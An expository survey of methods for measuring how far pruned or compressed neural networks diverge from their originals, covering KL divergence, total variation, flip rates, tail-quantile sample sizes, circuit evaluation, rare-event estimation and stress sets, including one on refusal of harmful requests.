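A divergence in nats doesn't measure how many of the network's choices have changed. Almeida Felicio measured how the two are related in 802 altered copies of 19 open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 211 were pruned: 66 by magnitude, 61 with Wanda, 60 with SparseGPT (which also adjusts the remaining weights) and 24 by removing whole layers. The others had quantised weights, quantised working memory or random noise added to their weights. The texts came from five collections, including school mathematics, exam questions and Wikipedia.

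The flip rate was usually close to the mean total variation. The flip rate divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. A mean total variation of 0.02 therefore usually meant that the top token changed at about 2% of positions.

A case with only two competing tokens shows why the ratio should be near one. Suppose pruning shifts the gap between their log-probabilities by a small amount *d*, up or down with equal chance. The top token changes only if the gap was smaller than *d* and the shift narrowed it. If the gaps are spread evenly with density *r*, the flip rate is *rd*/2. The shift also changes the original top token's probability by *d* times the slope of the curve of probability against gap. That curve rises from 1/2 at a gap of zero towards 1, so its slope integrates to 1/2, and the mean total variation is also *rd*/2. In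 real networks, large gaps are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, and other tokens' probabilities also change, which lowers it. Almeida Felicio found that these two effects roughly cancel.

The ratio usually holds but is not guaranteed. Almeida Felicio proved a weaker result, that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the difference in probability between the full network's two leading tokens. For any threshold *h*, the flip rate is therefore at most the share of positions where that difference is below *h*, plus twice the mean total variation divided by *h*. If the mean total variation is 0.01 and 5% of positions have a difference below 0.2, up to 15% of positions could flip, although the usual ratio would predict about 1%. Across the measured copies, the flip rate was a median of only 16% of its proven upper bound.

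KL divergence is harder to convert into a flip rate, the share of positions where pruning changes the most likely token. When pruning disturbs the log-probabilities by a small amount, the gap between the two leading tokens changes in proportion to the disturbance, and so does the flip rate. KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance, because it has its minimum, zero, where nothing has changed. The flip rate is therefore roughly a coefficient times the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient ranged from 0.13 to 0.565, depending on the model and the texts, so a mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats could correspond to flips at anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of positions.

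Most of this variation arises because evaluators average the divergence before taking the square root. Suppose one pruned network has a divergence of 0.01 nats at every position, while another has 1 nat at 1% of positions and zero elsewhere. Both means are 0.01 nats, but the average of the square roots, which tracks flips more closely, is 0.1 for the first network and 0.01 for the second. On school mathematics, where most tokens are nearly certain, a few positions accounted for most of the divergence, and a given KL divergence produced fewer flips than on ordinary prose.

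This can reverse comparisons between altered copies. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of copies, drawn from different models and text collections, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. In 10.8% of the pairs, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence. Total variation gave the wrong order in 1.3% of pairs. When the comparison was limited to a single model and a single collection, KL divergence gave the wrong order in only 0.2% of pairs.

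Total variation is less useful when rare failures matter, because it cannot exceed 1 at any position. If the full network is certain of the right token, total variation is about the same whether the pruned network gives that token a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 22,000. KL divergence is about 4.6 nats in the first case and 10 nats in the second. This sensitivity to a few extreme positions makes KL divergence better than total variation at detecting large failures, but worse at predicting flips.

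Almeida Felicio tested the findings twice with predictions registered in advance. The first test used a new collection of Python programs and eight of the original models. In all eight, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, and the ratio of flips to total variation lay between 0.98 and 1.05, though the registered range was wide (0.76 to 1.29). Three further predictions about KL divergence failed in at least half the models. The worst failure was the prediction that all compression methods follow one curve to within 5.5%. It was false for every model, with deviations of up to 43%. That criterion was very strict, since only 38% of the original results would have met it. Still, SparseGPT and Wanda typically produced 21% and 12% more flips on code than the curve predicted, so KL divergence understated the effect of these two pruning methods.

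The second test used three new models and four text collections. Of the 38 compressed copies that ran on real low-precision software or came from public releases, 37 had a ratio of flips to total variation between 0.89 and 1.29. But on code the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Almeida Felicio also used one collection to predict flips on another. The median errors were 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL divergence. For Mistral-Nemo, the error with total variation exceeded the registered limit of 10%.

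These results may not extend to circuits. Almeida Felicio expects the ratio to hold where compression disturbs the outputs much as random noise would. Researchers choose a circuit's components for a particular task, so the disturbance may be nothing like noise. Almeida Felicio also left the most heavily altered copies out of the fits, including some with 50% to 70% of their weights removed, and a circuit may keep far less of the network than those copies did.

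A lower divergence does not imply a better model either. Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 quantised copies of one Qwen model and found a correlation of −0.72 between KL divergence and benchmark scores. Among the 17 copies closest to the original, that correlation was zero. KL divergence in those 17 still correlated at 0.94 with the number of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but this correlation was only 0.55 in a similar group of copies of another model.

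### What to report besides the mean

An evaluator should report the mean KL divergence and the mean total variation separately for each kind of text, with the number of positions averaged. The evaluator should also state the direction of the KL divergence and whether the prefixes came from people, the full network or the pruned network. Where both networks can run on the texts of interest, counting flips directly takes no more computation than a divergence does, as Almeida Felicio points out. For a circuit tested with resample ablation, the evaluator can either average the divergence over random draws or average the circuit's output probabilities first and then compute one divergence. The second method never gives a larger value than the first and may give a much smaller one.

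The texts used to measure KL divergence are worth reading. When Almeida Felicio had Gemma models continue raw Wikipedia excerpts by greedy decoding, 99% to 100% of the continuations repeated more than half of their four-token sequences. On these looping texts, a given KL divergence came with about a tenth as many flips. Almeida Felicio discarded the looping texts, but someone who saw only the mean divergence would not have noticed the problem.

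Units and methods of estimation can change the figure even more. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found a median divergence of 0.44 bits per byte between language models and their 8-bit versions. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.2 nats per token. Almeida Felicio's median for simple rounding to 8 bits was 0.0009 nats per token, more than a thousand times smaller. The two studies used different models and measured different things. Kishino and colleagues computed the log-probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 texts, then estimated the divergence as half the variance, across texts, of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, rather than averaging divergences over positions. They add that their values depend on the choice of texts, and that they did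 not examine the effect of using texts from a different domain.

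## How bad are the worst ordinary inputs?

If the mean KL divergence is 0.02 nats, up to 2% of positions could reach 1 nat, but the mean doesn't show whether any do. An evaluator can find out by sorting the individual divergences. The largest is the sample maximum. A tail quantile is a level that only a small, stated share of inputs exceed, such as the 99th percentile, which 1% exceed, or the 99.9th, which 0.1% exceed.

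These figures take almost no extra work once the evaluator has the mean, but they depend on far fewer inputs than the mean does. In a sample of 1,000, only about ten inputs lie above the 99th percentile, and the sample may by chance include none of the worst inputs.

### How many inputs to draw

Suppose the evaluator draws inputs independently from the test distribution. Each input's divergence has a 99% chance of falling below the true 99th percentile, so the chance that all *n* do is 0.99 to the power of *n*. For 299 draws, that is just under 5%, so the largest divergence has a 95% chance of reaching or exceeding the true 99th percentile. If the largest is 0.3 nats, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of inputs exceed 0.3 nats. This holds for any distribution of divergences.

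The evaluator needs about 3/δ random draws to bound the level that a share δ of inputs exceed, or about 3,000 draws for one input in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million. The same numbers apply when the evaluator fixes a tolerance in advance and counts failures. If none of 3,000 random inputs exceeds the tolerance, the true failure rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A few failures raise this limit, but the test is still useful. In the first section's example, ten of 100,000 prompts exceeded the tolerance. If the 100,000 prompts were drawn at random, the true failure rate is at most 0.017%, with 95% confidence.

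The sample maximum is a crude bound, because a single extreme input can make it very large. For a tighter one, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, use a value slightly below the maximum. To bound the percentile *p*, written as a fraction, the evaluator sorts the *n* divergences from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank *k*, which is (*p* + *m*) · *n* rounded up, where *m* is a small safety margin. This value is too low only if at least *k* of the draws fall below the true percentile. Each draw does so with probability *p*, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

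confidence = probability that Binomial(*n*, *p*) is at most *k* − 1

If *k* equals *n*, the bound is the sample maximum and the confidence is 1 − *p*ⁿ, as in the calculation for 299 draws.

| Percentile to bound | Confidence | Divergence used as the bound | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | largest | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 52nd largest | 1,282 |
| 99th | 95% | largest | 299 |
| 99th | 95% | 6th largest | 1,049 |
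| 99th | 99% | 9th largest | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 16th largest | 31,236 |
| 99.9999th | 95% | largest | about 3 million |

The rows for 299 and 3 million draws follow from the formula, and the other sample sizes come from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. The exact formula is worth using because it requires only 1,049 draws in a case where Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, would require 59,915.

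The bound requires independent draws, and positions in the same document are not independent. An evaluator with 3 million positions from 3,000 documents can take the largest divergence in each document and treat these values as 3,000 draws. The bound then applies to documents, and it can rule out failures in more than one document in a thousand, but not failures as rare as one in a million.

Random sampling cannot put an upper limit on the networks' largest disagreement, however large the sample. If they disagree badly on one input in 100 million, a random sample of 3 million has a 97% chance of including no such inputs. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the evaluator sampled from.

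### Three circuits and a million pairs of inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three circuits published by other researchers to see how far the tail lies from the mean in practice. Two come from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and one from a four-layer model made only of attention operations.

The first circuit performs indirect object identification, which means identifying who receives something. Given "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model should continue with "Tiffany". The docstring circuit takes the start of a Python function and a partly written description of its parameters, and predicts which parameter comes next. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any two-digit number above 94 is acceptable.

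The study used resample ablation on individual connections, taking the replacement values from a second, "corrupted" input. For each connection outside the circuit, the researchers took the receiving component's input, subtracted the sending component's output on the original, "clean" input, and added the sending component's output on the corrupted input. For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and computed KL(full, pruned) for all one million clean-corrupted pairs.

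They ran a second version with a million independently drawn pairs, matched as in the original circuit research. For indirect objects, the clean and corrupted sentences have the same place and object, and only the names differ. For docstrings, only the parameter names in the description differ. For greater-than, the event and the century stay the same. The table gives the divergences in nats.

| | Indirect object | Docstring | Greater-than |
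|---|---|---|---|
| Freely mixed pairs: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Freely mixed pairs: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Freely mixed pairs: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Original pairing: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Original pairing: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Original pairing: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

With freely mixed pairs, the mean alone shows that the circuit doesn't match the full network, so the tail adds little. The mean is 5.15 nats, roughly what would result if the full network always gave the right name a probability of 100% and the circuit gave it 0.6%.

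The tail is more informative under the original pairing. The indirect-object circuit's mean is 0.59 nats, and its maximum is 8.83 nats, 15 times as large. If the full network is certain of a name, a circuit that differs from it by 8.83 nats gives that name about 1 chance in 6,800. The percentiles are somewhat reassuring, because only 1% of pairs reached 2.49 nats, while a mean of 0.59 alone would allow up to 24%.

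### What the worst pairs have in common

The worst freely mixed pair for the indirect-object circuit combined the sentence about Tiffany with "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The full network strongly favoured "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer was "them", which would sensibly complete the corrupted sentence. The circuit also ranked "them" first for seven of the next nine pairs.

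Six of the ten worst pairs had a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace, in the clean sentence, although the task uses eight objects in total. The other four, including the worst, had a basketball. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may be inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when a romantic object appears. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, but also on some other objects and combinations of object and place.

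Seven of the ten worst pairs listed for the original pairing involve a kiss or a necklace, which supports the romantic pattern. The clean and corrupted sentences in this pairing contain the same object, so a clash of objects can't be the cause. In all ten pairs, the circuit named the giver again. For example, it predicted "Jacob" as the end of a sentence in which Jacob gives Stephen a necklace. The romantic pattern is only a correlation, and nobody in the study identified the components responsible.

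For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst freely mixed pairs shared one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", which did not appear in the clean input. Components outside the circuit can evidently pass a parameter name to the answer. The researchers looked for a general explanation of the docstring failures but could not confirm one statistically.

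The greater-than circuit was more robust, and its top answer matched the full network's even in its ten worst freely mixed pairs. The divergence was largest when the clean year was high, such as 1694, because the corrupted year always ended in 01. Five endings are acceptable after 94 (95 to 99), while 98 are acceptable after 01. If each network spread its probability evenly over the acceptable endings, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3 nats, a little over half of the 5.31 observed.

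Under the original pairing, the greater-than circuit's worst case was a sentence about sanctions that began in 1520. The full network's top three answers were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are acceptable, but the full network seems to rank round numbers higher and the circuit does not. A test that only checked whether the answer was acceptable would have missed this difference.

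### How far to trust the result

The million freely mixed pairs contain only 1,000 clean inputs. A kind of sentence that makes up 0.3% of the task would be missing from 1,000 draws about 5% of the time, however many corrupted inputs the researchers paired with each one. Because the pairs are not independent, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 draws, which they regard as cautious. On that basis, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with about 93% confidence. The pairs in the original-pairing test are independent, so its 99th percentiles are very precise. Even so, the maximum of a million draws has only a 63% chance of reaching the true one-in-a-million level.

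Free mixing is also open to dispute. The researchers argue that, in the published explanation, the indirect-object mechanism depends on names and not on places or objects, so changing the place or object outside the circuit should make no difference. But the original work found and tested the circuit with everything except the names held fixed. Free mixing also disturbs whatever the full network uses to keep track of the rest of the sentence, so the high divergences are compatible with the narrower claim that the circuit chooses between names in a given sentence.

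Each maximum also depends on the corrupted input as well as the clean one. Five of the ten worst indirect-object pairs shared a corrupted sentence, so some of the failures may say more about the replacement values than about the clean inputs. Averaging over all the corrupted inputs for each clean one would separate the two. (Choosing the replacement deliberately to do the most damage is a stricter test.)

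The sizes of the largest divergences are also doubtful. In two of the ten worst freely mixed pairs for indirect objects, the circuit ranked the right name first. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the top-ranked token must have a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. If the original network is nearly certain of the right name, the circuit should therefore diverge from it by at most about 10.8 nats, but the reported divergences for these two pairs are 13.50 and 13.35. The answers listed under the original pairing fit their divergences better, although the worst indirect-object pair listed there has a divergence of 7.07 nats, below the reported maximum of 8.83.

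The firmer result comes from the original pairing, in which two of the three circuits sometimes fail badly on simple sentences from their own task. These sentences are ordinary only in a narrow sense, since they all follow a few templates with words from fixed lists. The percentiles would not apply, for example, to a sentence about giving away an object that isn't one of the eight on the list.

### Probabilities too small to sample

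A system that answers a billion questions a day would produce a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day. To rule out a failure rate that high by random sampling, an evaluator would need to run about 3 billion inputs through both networks. Researchers have developed ways to estimate very small probabilities with far fewer runs, but only for the behaviour of one model at a time.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top answer on random inputs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, with 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each method to about 65,000 runs.

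Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which a rare event is common, then weights each result to correct for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and the altered distribution makes every input that causes it 100,000 times as likely. The event then occurs in about 100 of 1,000 draws. Each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of an event, so the estimate is about 100/100,000 divided by 1,000, or about one in a million.

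Wu and Hilton used gradients to find a good altered distribution. Gradients estimate how much the target token's score would rise if a particular input token changed. One of their methods adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The other, which did better on the largest model, changes an input one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

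Importance sampling requires the evaluator to know how likely each input was under the original distribution. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they drew every token independently, but tokens in real text depend on one another. The method also has to find inputs that cause the event, or its estimate will be zero however common the event is. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be infeasible to reverse. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

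Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the event. The evaluator runs the model on random inputs and records its internal activations just before the output. The main version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 runs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This version assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly at extreme values.

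Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that both were more accurate than random sampling. However, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. The adjustment replaced estimates of zero with small positive numbers. In practice, an evaluator would not know the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, and activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest. They added a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one in a million event can be split into six steps, each with a one in ten chance of following from the last.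 At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, varies the copies at random and raises the threshold for how close they must be.

The new method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who wants to avoid false reassurance may prefer that bias. The new method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than guarantees.

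Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the worst inputs in a small test. For each query, they measured the probability *p* that the model would give a particular harmful answer, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about the same amount. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

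Suppose one query in 100 scores above −1, and one in 1,000 scores above −0.5. These scores correspond to probabilities of 7% and 19%. If the score keeps rising by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer, one query in 100,000 would score above 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 55%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for harmful answers were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst query, 34% of forecasts were too low. The researchers tested the method on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set. It assumes that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail.

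### Estimating the gap between two networks

None of the papers cited here applies these rare-event methods to the gap between two networks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from a copy that has been altered to be unsafe, then weighting each answer by the probability the original gave it divided by the probability the copy gave it. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same kind of ratio, but the paper does not use the ratio to measure how far the two models differ.

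Wu and Hilton define their problem for any yes-or-no property of a model's output, so an evaluator could treat the full and pruned networks as one large model and estimate how often their divergence exceeds a tolerance. Importance sampling would then need to find inputs on which the networks disagree, which is itself a search problem. Activation extrapolation would need a joint distribution for both networks' activations. Because the networks share weights, their activations are closely related, and recombining parts of them as if they were independent could create disagreements that no real input produces.

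Extreme-value forecasting would be the easiest to adapt, since every input already has a divergence. But a pruned network may fail only on unusual inputs that would have activated a mechanism in the removed part, and its divergences on ordinary inputs may give no sign of this. In the first section's example of 100,000 prompts, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing all ten bad ones. Its ten highest divergences would then all be 0.001 nats, and a line fitted to them would not predict a divergence of 5 nats.

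## What do test sets built around suspected weak points reveal?

Random samples can easily miss rare inputs, but an evaluator who suspects a particular weakness can test for it directly. For example, if pruning may have damaged a language model's ability to write Haskell, a little-used programming language, the evaluator can write 300 Haskell prompts instead of relying on a random sample to include them. A test set built around a suspected weakness is called a stress set.

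To build a stress set, the evaluator names a hazard, meaning a kind of input on which the removed part of the network may have mattered, and collects inputs of that kind. The evaluator then runs the original and pruned networks on every input and records how far their outputs diverge or whether the answer changes. The evaluator also needs a control set that resembles the stress set except for the hazard. Without it, the evaluator could easily mistake damage that affects inputs in general for damage specific to the hazard.

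Suppose the suspected weak point is long contexts. Each stress prompt states a fact, then asks about it after 20,000 words of unrelated text. The control prompts use the same facts and questions with only 200 words in between. If pruning lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on the long prompts and from 95% to 65% on the short ones, the network has become worse at answering questions in general. If accuracy on the short prompts falls only to 94%, the damage is specific to questions asked long after the fact was stated.

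Measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points can lead to a different conclusion than measuring it as a proportion of the original accuracy. A fall from 90% to 60% is three times as large in percentage points as a fall from 30% to 20%, but in both cases the pruned network gets two thirds as many answers right as the full network. The full network must also do reasonably well on the stress set, because if its accuracy is already near chance, pruning can't lower it much.

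### Corrupted photographs

Hooker and colleagues had found that gradual magnitude pruning reduced ImageNet classifiers' accuracy much more on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) asked how much pruning a network can withstand on such images. They pruned image classifiers in repeated rounds, retraining them after each round, and tested them on photographs altered by noise, blur, fog, JPEG compression and similar corruptions.

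The researchers first checked how closely a pruned network resembles its original near familiar images. They added random noise to the pixels of 1,000 test images, repeated this 100 times, and counted how often the two networks chose the same label. As a control, they used a separately trained, unpruned network of the same design. The pruned networks agreed with the original clearly more often than this control, although agreement fell as more weights were removed. In another test, the researchers hid all but the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the original. The pruned networks could still classify these images confidently, unlike the separately trained network. Pruning and retraining had therefore preserved some of the original's way of reaching decisions, as well as its accuracy.

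To measure how much pruning is safe, Liebenwein and colleagues defined a network's prune potential as the largest share of the network that can be removed before its test error exceeds the original's by more than a chosen margin. They set the margin at 0.5 percentage points and calculated prune potential for ordinary and corrupted images. The table gives averages over all the corruptions. A filter is a group of weights that detects one pattern across the whole image.

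| Network and dataset | Parts removed | Prune potential, ordinary images (%) | Prune potential, corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | weights | 84.9 | 66.7 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | filters | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0 | 80.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | filters | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | filters | 86.2 | 75.7 |
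| ResNet18, ImageNet | weights | 85.8 | 63.6 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | filters | 13.7 | 13.5 |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 both tolerated losing 98% of their weights on ordinary images, so testing on those images did not reveal that one was much more fragile on corrupted images. Averages also hide large differences between corruptions. For ResNet20, JPEG compression barely changed the prune potential, but some kinds of pixel noise reduced it almost to zero.

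Prune potential can make the damage look larger than it is, because it counts a network as failing as soon as its error passes a narrow margin. The researchers also measured how much more error the corruptions added to the pruned network than to the original. This comparison accounts for general damage, as a control set does. For ResNet20 the extra error was modest, reaching about 2 percentage points when they removed weights and 3 when they removed filters.

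Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, found that some kinds of pruning make networks more robust. They applied six compression methods to five networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested the results on the same collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Two traditional methods, which prune either once before fine-tuning or gradually during training, lowered accuracy on these images, in line with the earlier result. Two "rewinding" methods, which return to an early point in training after each cut and train again, improved it moderately. The largest gains came from two methods that never train the weights and instead search for a mask that makes a random network accurate.

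Standard corruptions cover only some spatial frequencies, the scales of detail at which an image varies, so Diffenderfer and colleagues also added wave patterns of every frequency to the test images. In one network with 80% of its weights removed, traditional pruning raised the error by as much as 10 percentage points for some waves, while the methods that search random networks lowered it by up to 50 points.

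Diffenderfer and colleagues compared accuracy at fixed levels of pruning, while Liebenwein and colleagues looked for the level at which error passed a margin. Diffenderfer and colleagues blamed the earlier results on unsuitable methods and on networks with too few spare weights. The choice of method can't be the whole explanation, because Liebenwein and colleagues restarted the same learning schedule each time they pruned, which is very close to one of the rewinding methods. A lack of spare weights can't be the whole explanation either, because VGG16 and WRN16-8 had equal prune potential on ordinary images but lost very different amounts of it on corrupted ones.

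The disagreement matters less for someone who wants the pruned network to behave like the original. A mask found in a random network has no trained original to match, and a pruned network that classifies foggy photographs better than its original still behaves differently from it on those photographs.

### Refusals, rare facts and stereotypes

Refusal of harmful requests is a natural weak point to test in language models, because ordinary text seldom calls for it. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and five other abilities in four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed whole blocks of layers: 2 of 16 from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, 4 of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and 7 of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before any retraining, the models kept at most 7% of their score on school mathematics and at most 5% on function calling (writing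 a correctly formatted request to another program).

The safety test contained 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Its score was the average of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the compliance rate on the harmless ones. The harmless requests were a control, since a model that refused everything would otherwise score 100%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so a model that produced only gibberish would count as complying with every request and score 50%.

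The pruned Llama's safety score fell from 0.83 to about 0.62. Gibberish would score 0.50, so the model kept only 39% of its original margin above that, and the raw ratio of 75% understates the damage. Its score on four-option knowledge questions fell from 0.32 to about 0.24, which is no better than guessing, even though it kept 76% of the raw score.

Even with this correction, refusal was among the less damaged abilities. On average over the four models, only instruction following was less damaged, and mathematics and function calling were damaged far more. Dhoka and colleagues therefore show that pruning weakened refusal, but not that it weakened refusal in particular. An evaluator who had run only the safety test could easily have concluded that the removed blocks specialised in safety.

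The pruning method also affects refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that detects harmful prompts and protects the components that matter for handling them. With 30% of the model pruned, it produced refusal rates up to 50% higher than a similar method without that protection, using the same amount of computation. This compares two pruned models, so it doesn't show how far either model's refusal rate had dropped from the original's.

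Pruning can even increase resistance to attack. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports a method designed for that purpose. With half its weights removed, Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted 91.6% of attacks, slightly more than the 90.2% resisted by the full model with a written instruction to behave safely. Pruning made Vicuna-7B safer when the instruction was absent but less safe when it was present. For that model, a stress set that always included the instruction would have led to the opposite conclusion from one that never did.

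*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found that compressed models generally kept a larger share of their accuracy on questions about obscure subjects than on questions about famous ones. Rare facts had been a suspected weak point because a mechanism that recalls one obscure fact contributes almost nothing to average loss. The paper tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of factual questions grouped by how well known their subjects are. When a fixed number of weights was removed from every small group, the share of accuracy retained on obscure subjects was 23 to 40 percentage points above the share retained overall.

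Lucky guesses may explain some of this, because the measure divides accuracy after pruning by accuracy before, without correcting for guessing. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about famous subjects and 10% of those about obscure ones, and 5 percentage points of each come from lucky guesses that pruning doesn't affect. If pruning destroys half the model's knowledge in both groups, accuracy falls to 32.5% and 7.5%. The model then keeps 54% of its accuracy on famous subjects and 75% on obscure ones, although it lost half its knowledge of each. The pattern was also less consistent on a second set of questions.

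Testing a model on the same questions before and after compression gives firmer evidence. Even light compression, such as removing 30% of weights with Wanda or dropping 5% of layers, made 22% to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers wrong. After Wu and colleagues adjusted the models' confidence scores to reflect how often answers were right, the median score for newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6 under light and moderate compression.

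They tested for bias with WinoBias, which checks whether a model associates occupations with the stereotypical gender. When they removed 15% of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, its preference for the stereotypical answer rose by about 7 percentage points on examples about men and fell by about 9 on examples about women, so the overall score hardly changed. In another pruned version, the preference fell by 53 points for secretaries and by 2 overall. The 95% interval for the fall for secretaries was 14 to 78 points. That interval overstates the certainty because the researchers were reporting the worst-affected groups out of many, and a test with enough occupations will show a large change in some of them by chance.

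### Finding the group that loses most

An evaluator using several stress sets to choose between pruned networks may care most about the damage to each network's worst-affected group of inputs. *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* (Zhang, 2026) shows why a score averaged over the groups cannot settle that choice. Suppose removing part A would do 4 units of damage to one of four groups of text and none to the others, while removing part B would do 1 unit to each. Both averages are 1, but the worst damage is 4 for A and 1 for B. If A and B swapped effects, the averages would stay the same but the better choice would be reversed, so no rule that uses only the averages can be right in both cases.

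With *G* groups of equal size, the damage to the worst-affected group can be up to *G* times the average, which is the same limit that the density-ratio bound gives for a kind of text with a share of 1/*G*. Scoring each group separately removes this uncertainty, but pruning scores usually measure the error at the layer where the weights are missing. Later layers may amplify one error and suppress another of the same size, so two masks with equal scores at that layer can differ greatly in their effect on the output.

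Zhang tested such scores on Llama-3.2-3B with four groups of text: general web text, Haskell code, questions about rare facts, and safety-related text. Over 32 combinations of pruning method, sparsity and calibration text, a score that kept the groups separate had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the damage to the worst-affected group. But those combinations include both light and heavy pruning, which are easy to tell apart. Among networks that SparseGPT had pruned to the same sparsity, the correlation was only 0.4, which is almost no evidence with only four networks at each sparsity level.

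A more elaborate score predicted that the networks it rated best would beat two alternatives by about 16%, but they were 6.0% worse than one and 7.7% worse than the other. Noise alone does not explain this error, because the score gave very similar results on separate halves of the data. Zhang concludes that scores that need little compute can produce a shortlist, but that choosing from it requires running each complete pruned network on each group.

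The final choice also needs to be tested on fresh text. In one trial, Zhang compared ten masks, and the best one was 4.87% better than its reference on the text used for choosing but 2.76% worse on new text. The best of ten noisy measurements is likely to have benefited from chance, and the same applies when an evaluator tries many pruned networks on one stress set and keeps the one that passes.

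Pruning to minimise the worst group's divergence can also leave that divergence higher on new text. Zhang removed a quarter of the experts from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in four rounds, once choosing experts to minimise the average KL divergence over the groups and once to minimise the largest group divergence. On new text, the worst group's divergence was 0.39 with the first criterion and 0.52 with the second. Zhang attributes this to the second criterion leaving two groups nearly tied for worst, so that a small difference between the old and new texts pushed one well above the other. This was a single experiment on one model. Divergence and loss again ranked methods differently. The first criterion gave a lower worst-group KL divergence than the best one-step method, but it raised the worst group's loss by 0.37, against 0.32 for a standard one-step method.

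### The text used to choose what to remove

Wanda scores each weight partly by the size of the inputs it multiplies on the calibration text. A weight that matters only for Haskell multiplies small values on English prose, so Wanda gives it a low score and will probably prune it unless the calibration text includes Haskell.

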